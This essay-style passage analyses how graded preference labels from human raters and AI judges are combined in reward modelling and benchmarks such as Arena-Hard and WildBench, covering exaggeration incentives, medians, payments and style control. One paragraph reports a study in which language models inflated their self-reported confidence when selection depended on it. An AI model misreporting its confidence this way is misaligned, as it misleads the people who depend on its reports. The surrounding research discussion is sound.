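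### Is one person's "much better" the same as another's?

Adding up benefits assumes that we can compare them between people. Rosa and Tom's different thresholds make this only mildly difficult, because they perceive the same differences and only label them differently. The comparison is harder when two people use a scale in the same way but have different amounts at stake.

The clinic example shows why exact and honest reports are not enough. Suppose that 50 residents live between the sites, 2.9 km from P and 7.1 km from Q. The other 50 live beyond Q, 7.1 km from Q and 17.1 km from P. For everyone, the farther site is 2.41 times as far away as the nearer one, so both groups report equally strong preferences. Yet the farther site adds 4.1 km for each person in the first group and 10 km for each person in the second. Total travel is 1,000 km if P is chosen and 707 km if Q is chosen, and the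 ratio of these totals is the 1.41 in the table. More precise reported ratios can't reduce this gap, because they contain no information about how one voter's kilometres compare with another's.

Whitfill and Slocum use money as the common unit. If each extra dollar matters equally to a person, five dollars is worth five times as much to them as one dollar. A dollar may still be worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so adding up dollar amounts gives more weight to people with more money.

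Whitfill and Slocum also divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation to put the raters on one scale. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all rewards by the same constant leaves the preferred model unchanged, but the theorem doesn't cover dividing different raters' amounts by different constants. If Rosa rates only medical answers, with amounts around $100, and Tom rates only style, with amounts around 20 cents, the division makes their amounts equally large, which erases the difference the amounts were meant to measure. Assigning prompts to raters at random would avoid this, because differences in spread would then mostly reflect the raters rather than the prompts.

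Voting theorists often rescale too, by requiring each person's benefits to add up to 1. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) gives two reasons: rescaling treats people fairly by putting them on the same scale, and without it voting rules could not guarantee any limit on the loss. This kind of fairness gives someone who hardly cares about the outcome as much influence as someone whose health depends on it.

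Rescaling also requires several options per person. If there are only two answers and the worse one is worth nothing, every voter's benefits become 1 and 0. The 80 people with a mild preference for B then each count as much as the 20 who need A, and B wins by 80 to 20 again. Rescaling works better for a rater who has labeled hundreds of pairs, because we can compare each label with that person's others.

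Counting votes also involves comparing preferences across people, because giving every preference the same weight assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. The choice is between making that assumption and measuring the stakes imperfectly.

Whitfill and Slocum avoid the issue in their theorem by treating the preference as the developer's own. A rater's label is then an estimate of how much an improvement should matter to the developer, and raters who use the scale differently can be calibrated on a shared set of pairs. This works for deciding that a medical error matters more than a spelling mistake, but when users want different things, the developer still has to decide how much each group's benefit counts.

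## Who gains by exaggerating how much better something is?

If a developer gives strong preferences more weight than mild ones, raters who care about the result have a reason to overstate their preferences. They can do this by ticking a different box, whereas a football team has to keep playing hard to increase its winning margin.

### Five raters and one scale

Suppose five raters compare answers A and B on a scale from −3 ("A is much better") to 3 ("B is much better"), and the developer favours A if the average rating is negative and B if it is positive. Three raters slightly prefer B, and the other two have a stronger preference for A.

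| What the raters do | Labels | Average | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answer honestly | 1, 1, 1, −2, −2 | −0.2 | A |
| One B supporter exaggerates | 3, 1, 1, −2, −2 | 0.2 | B |
| Both A supporters respond | 3, 1, 1, −3, −3 | −0.2 | A |
| Everyone exaggerates | 3, 3, 3, −3, −3 | 0.6 | B |

The last average is exactly three times what five plain votes would give, so the labels now record only the vote. A loses even though its supporters care more, the kind of case a scale is supposed to catch.

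A wider scale gives a lone exaggerator more power. Suppose four raters tick −2 and the fifth exaggerates. On a scale from −3 to 3, the fifth can tick 3, but the average is still −1. On a scale from −10 to 10, the fifth can tick 10 and raise the average to 0.4. If all five exaggerate as much as they can, the majority wins on either scale.

Some raters may care about the size of the average, for instance because it becomes the target for the reward gap. Suppose a rater thinks the right gap is 1, and the other four labels are 1, 1, 2 and 2. Honestly reporting 1 would make the average 1.4, so the rater does best by claiming to prefer the worse answer and reporting −1, which makes the average exactly 1.

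Cleaning the data doesn't necessarily help. In the five-rater example, Nvidia's filter for HelpSteer2 would discard both A supporters' ratings and record a 1, or a 2 if one B supporter exaggerated. Exaggerating also gains a rater much more under a scaled training loss than under a loss margin.

Matías Núñez and Jean-François Laslier studied the same effect in elections. *Preference Intensity Representation* (2014) shows that voting rules which add up ballots are strategically equivalent in large elections if they share the same extreme ballots. Strategic voters use only the ends of the scale, so letting them grade candidates from 0 to 10 changes nothing if they could already give either 0 or 10. This doesn't hold for small electorates, where their earlier paper *Overstating* (2010) found that voters need not exaggerate, though extra grades still hardly change which candidates can win. The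 five raters are a simpler case, because with only two answers, ticking 3 can never hurt someone who just wants B to win.

### A plain vote or a median

If a developer records only which answer each rater prefers, raters cannot exaggerate how much better it is. When there are two answers and one decision, a rater who wants B to win also cannot help it by voting for A. But if three of five raters vote for B, B wins however strongly the other two prefer A.

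Using the median, or middle label, keeps the scale. The median of the honest labels is 1, and it stays at 1 if a B supporter ticks 3 or an A supporter ticks −3. The rater who wanted a gap of 1 can get it by ticking 1.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, analysed rules of this kind for single-peaked preferences, where each person has an ideal outcome and likes other outcomes less the further they are from it. No one then gains by giving a false label, because it either leaves the median unchanged or moves it away from that person's ideal. Moulin also proved that every efficient rule that treats people equally and lets no one gain this way is a median, possibly with some fixed ballots added. A cautious developer could add two ballots at zero to the five labels, so that B gets a lead only if at least four raters prefer it.

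Even with honest raters, the median is less precise than the average. If their errors are normal, the median of seven labels is about as precise as the average of five. The median also follows the majority, so A's supporters lose again. Under Moulin's rule, people report their ideal outcome, not how much they care about it. A rater who wants B to win by as much as possible can honestly tick 3, and if everyone wants the largest possible win for their side, the labels carry no more information than votes.

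### Raters who want to steer a language model

Because a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons at once, raters can exaggerate even without strength labels. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse raters who each have a private reward function, a weighted sum of known features of an answer. Each rater wants the finished language model to score well on their own function, while the developer wants the highest average score across all raters' functions.

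Raters only choose between answers, but they can choose as if they had a different reward function. An honest rater with a modest preference would sometimes pick the answer they like less. The same rater can make the reward gap look much larger by always picking the answer they prefer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters can manipulate two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In the proof, this rater disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

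A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. The central theorem implies that with k raters, no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The proof turns training into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either let one fixed voter decide or always choose between the same two options.

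Suppose Tom is the fixed voter among five. He values one answer at 1 and another at 0.99, while the other four value the first at 0 and the second at 0.99. Tom's choice gives an average benefit of 0.2, while the other answer would have given 0.99. This is a worst case over all possible preferences, so it doesn't mean that a developer with 1,000 raters would usually lose 99.9% of the benefit.

With extra assumptions, including that the language model can adjust every feature independently, Kleine Buening and colleagues get much closer to the best result. Their method estimates each rater's feature weights separately and takes the median across raters for each feature. It then picks the language model that does best under the least favourable estimates consistent with the data. Under these assumptions, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons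 per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

The method pays for this in accuracy. For k raters, d features and n comparisons per rater, the bound on the shortfall is roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n).

Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. If the number of raters doubles, each has to label four times as many pairs to keep the second term from rising, which makes eight times as many in total.

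The median also discards the size of preferences. If the language model can adjust each feature freely, only the sign of the median weight affects what it does. Suppose three raters mildly dislike emojis, with a weight of −0.1, and two love them, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34, so using emojis would give more total benefit, but the median is −0.1 and the model avoids them. Exaggerating the dislike to −1 wouldn't change the model's behavior, but neither does the strength of the other two raters' honest preference. The method comes close to the highest average benefit only when the median and average weights are similar. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave reward functions that aren't weighted sums of known features to future work.

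*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, warns that raters become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers. It cites work showing that the standard method can act like a Borda count, which ranks options by their average win rate. Suppose three of the five raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. A's average win rate is 80% and B's is 70%. The two B supporters can exaggerate their dislike of A using only win–loss labels. If they falsely claim that C beats A, A's average drops to 60% and B comes first.

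Payments can discourage lying while still using the size of each rater's preference. Suppose that each of the three B supporters would pay $1 to get B, and each of the two A supporters would pay $2 to get A. The developer picks the answer with the larger total, which is A. If a rater's report changes the result, the developer charges that rater for the net loss to the others. A B supporter who claims $3 gets B but has to pay $2, which is more than B is worth to them, because the other four together favour A by $2. But if two B supporters agree to claim $3 each, B wins and neither is charged, because the other four raters' totals are tied in each case. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several proposals that extend this kind of rule to human feedback, but they consider payments often impractical.

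Some researchers study raters who give feedback repeatedly. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) seeks a rule for platforms such as navigation apps that keeps workers truthful while the platform's average loss shrinks towards zero. These theorems describe what raters could gain by lying, but they aren't evidence that many raters try.

### Raters who want to be paid

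Many paid raters have no stake in which answer wins. A company can't check their preferences against a correct answer, so it might pay them for agreeing with each other.

Paying raters to agree with each other can favour hedging. Suppose a rater finds B much better but thinks another rater has a 50% chance of ticking 3, a 30% chance of ticking 1 and a 20% chance of ticking −1. If pay falls with the squared distance between the two labels, the best label is 2, because an honest 3 risks a large penalty. If pay requires an exact match, the best label is whichever one the other rater is most likely to tick. If most raters tick "slightly better", each has a reason to keep doing so. Raters could also agree perfectly by always preferring the first answer without reading either.

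A vendor has the opposite incentive when a developer judges it by weighted kappa. Hedged labels lower kappa, and the vendor can raise it by training people to use stronger ones.

Check questions avoid some of these problems. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a company that can inspect only some of a rater's work. When raters respond strategically to the inspection, the company's test improves only at a rate of about 1/√(n log n) for n inspected answers, instead of exponentially. The study recommends check questions that have highly certain answers and look like ordinary questions. In its experiments, such questions revealed raters' behaviour better than instructions planted to test attention.

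A pair with a highly certain winner is usually lopsided, so a rater could pass every check that uses such pairs and still guess on close ones, where the choice is most informative. The size of the winner's advantage is also less certain than which item wins. If the company marks only "much better" as correct, it will teach raters to use that label more.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that comparing raters with experts works poorly for preferences, because raters legitimately differ. They propose checking whether raters agree with themselves, and analyse bonuses based on the result. This doesn't penalise unusual tastes, but it can reward raters for following a simple rule. Someone who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent, even if the answers are shown in a different order, while a careful rater may sometimes change their mind.

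Both studies examine whether raters work carefully, but not how pay affects their use of "much better". An experiment could randomly assign raters to a flat rate, a bonus for agreement or a bonus for passing checks, give them all the same pairs, and compare their choices and strength labels.

A study might also test a payment that separates a rater's own taste from other people's. The rater first picks answer A or B, then predicts the chance that another rater will pick B, and loses money in proportion to the squared error. Someone who believes the chance is 75% expects a penalty of 0.19 for predicting 75%, and 0.25 for either hedging at 50% or exaggerating to 100%. But the prediction measures how many raters would agree, not how strongly they prefer the answer, so an answer that only corrects a spelling mistake would still get nearly 100%.

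Such a penalty can also be too weak if the person reporting cares about the result. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested language models that had already produced an answer and a confidence level. When selection depended on reported confidence, the models reported confidence 22 percentage points higher than under a neutral request, and 96% of the eligible reports crossed the cutoff for selection. A squared-error penalty cut the increase to 7 points, but 52% still crossed. These were language models reporting on their own answers, so the numbers may not carry over to people.

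### Evaluations that count decisive wins extra

Developers have a stake in how well their models do in comparisons. They can't fill in the labels, but they can change the answers.

In Arena-Hard, a language model compares another model's answers to 500 prompts with those of a baseline model and gives one of five verdicts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports that a strong preference counts as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (LMSYS, 2024), by the benchmark's creators, explains that penalising big losses more than small ones helps to separate models. WildBench (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), built from real users' requests, gives 1 point for a much better answer and 0.5 for a slightly better one, and subtracts the same amounts for losses.

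Here is how two imaginary models would score on 100 prompts:

| Model | Results | Wins counted equally | Arena-Hard's weights | WildBench's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 slight wins, 40 slight losses | 60% | 60% | 0.10 |
| Y | 40 decisive wins, 60 slight losses | 40% | 67% | 0.10 |

Y loses most of its comparisons but beats X under Arena-Hard's weights. This ranking could be right if Y's wins matter more to users than its losses, for example because Y corrects dangerous medical advice. It is a problem if the judge readily gives large margins for something that users value less, such as length.

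Style affects scores on Arena-Hard. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) gave Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about how to write, and scored its answers with and without an adjustment for style.

| Instruction | Ordinary score | Score adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| More detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| More markdown formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
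| No markdown formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for detail added nine points to the ordinary score. The detailed answers could have won more comparisons or won the same ones by more, so the gain may not come from the extra weight given to decisive wins. An experiment by LMSYS suggests that this weight isn't the main cause. Claude 3 Opus rated answers "significantly better" much less often than GPT-4-Turbo did, yet asking GPT-3.5-Turbo for detail raised its score by 12.8 points when Claude was the judge and by 6.7 points when GPT-4-Turbo was. Anyone with the saved verdicts could test this directly by counting every win once and checking whether the gain from detail shrinks.

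Length alone doesn't explain the gains either. Telling GPT-3.5-Turbo to be "chatty" made its answers 10% to 14% longer but raised its score by less than a point with either judge. The detailed answers may have been more helpful as well as longer.

Recording only wins doesn't remove the incentive to polish style. Voters in the chatbot arena don't say how much better an answer is, but style still affects the rankings. When Arena, which runs the site, adjusted for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. A feature that tips close comparisons helps a model most when every win counts equally, whereas one that turns narrow wins into decisive ones helps only when decisive wins count extra.

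The adjustment, called style control, adds differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry model and removes their estimated effect on winning from the ratings. On LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* leaderboard of November 2024, this moved o1-mini from first place (92.0) to fourth (79.3), while the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose answers were about half as long, rose from third to first.

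Style control began as an option, but Yorke reports that it is part of the official configuration of Arena-Hard 2.0. In Li and colleagues' test, it removes the advantage of longer answers but may overcorrect for formatting. Compared with giving no instruction, asking Llama for markdown barely changed its ordinary score but lowered its adjusted score by seven points. The adjustment also doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, and developers can still exploit features it doesn't cover, such as a confident tone.

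WildBench turns a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is longer than the other by more than a set number of characters, but a decisive win keeps its full point. This stops length from deciding close comparisons. It also doubles what an answer over that limit gains by impressing the judge enough to turn a slight win into a decisive one, from half a point to a whole point.

There is still a statistical case for giving decisive verdicts more weight, because they are more repeatable. Yorke ran the same GPT-4.1 judge repeatedly on the same answers to Arena-Hard prompts. Its choice of winner or tie changed on 43% of the prompts it had called even, but on only about 5% of those with the largest margins. However, repeatable verdicts can be wrong, for example if the judge consistently favors long answers.

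The weight of 3 has no such justification. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, instead convert the judge's score difference into a probability,

σ(β × score difference),

and use it as a soft label. They choose β by maximum likelihood and need no human votes on the model they are rating. When they counted every win equally, ratings from eight different judges missed the human ratings by an average of 28 to 63 Elo points, depending on the judge. With the probabilities, the average error fell to 17.9. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also got more accurate rankings from graded preferences than from plain wins.

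Calibration doesn't necessarily make decisive wins less valuable. If a slight win counts as a 60% chance and a decisive one as 90%, the decisive win is four times as far from 50%, which is more than Arena-Hard's factor of three. But with calibration the ratio comes from the data, and once the probability is close to 100%, an even bigger win adds almost nothing.

### Which remedy works against whom?

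| Remedy | Raters with a stake | Paid raters without one | Developers of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap or fewer levels | Limits the influence of each label | Gives no reason to take more care, and loses detail | Reduces the bonus for decisive wins, but not for tipping close ones |
| A fixed budget of strong labels | Makes them choose where to exaggerate | Can force honest raters to give false labels | Doesn't stop style from earning the strong labels |
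| The median | Stops one rater from moving the result far | Limits the harm from one careless rater | Limits the effect of one unusual judge, but not of a taste that judges share |
| Rescaling each rater's labels | Removes uniform exaggeration | Corrects for harsh or cautious habits | Corrects for a judge's habits, but not its tastes |

Suppose Rosa and Tom each label 100 pairs, and "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". Rosa uses the strong label ten times, so her labels have a total weight of 120. Tom uses it every time, so his total is 300. If each of them may use it only ten times, Tom's total also drops to 120, but he may use his strong labels where he expects other labelers to be closely divided, rather than where he cares most. And if 25 of Rosa's pairs really deserve the strong label, she has to understate 15 of them. Whitfill and Slocum's proposed spending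 budget would allow finer choices, but it would have the same two problems.

Rescaling divides each rater's labels by their root-mean-square size, which works like a budget but needs no enforcement. Tom's 3s all become 1s. Rosa's ten strong labels become 2.2 and her other labels 0.75, so she has more influence than Tom on the pairs she feels strongly about. Tom can copy her by ticking "slightly better" on pairs he doesn't care about and saving "much better" for the ones he wants to influence. Rescaling also needs many labels from each person, while the median needs several people for each pair. A developer who collects one label per pair from a large crowd can use neither rescaling nor the median, so a cap or a plain choice is safer if those people care about the result.

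The four remedies do little about long or showy answers, because a judge who calls such an answer much better is reporting their real opinion. Whoever runs the evaluation has to adjust for length and showiness, or have people check a sample of the "much better" verdicts carefully enough to see whether the answers deserved them.
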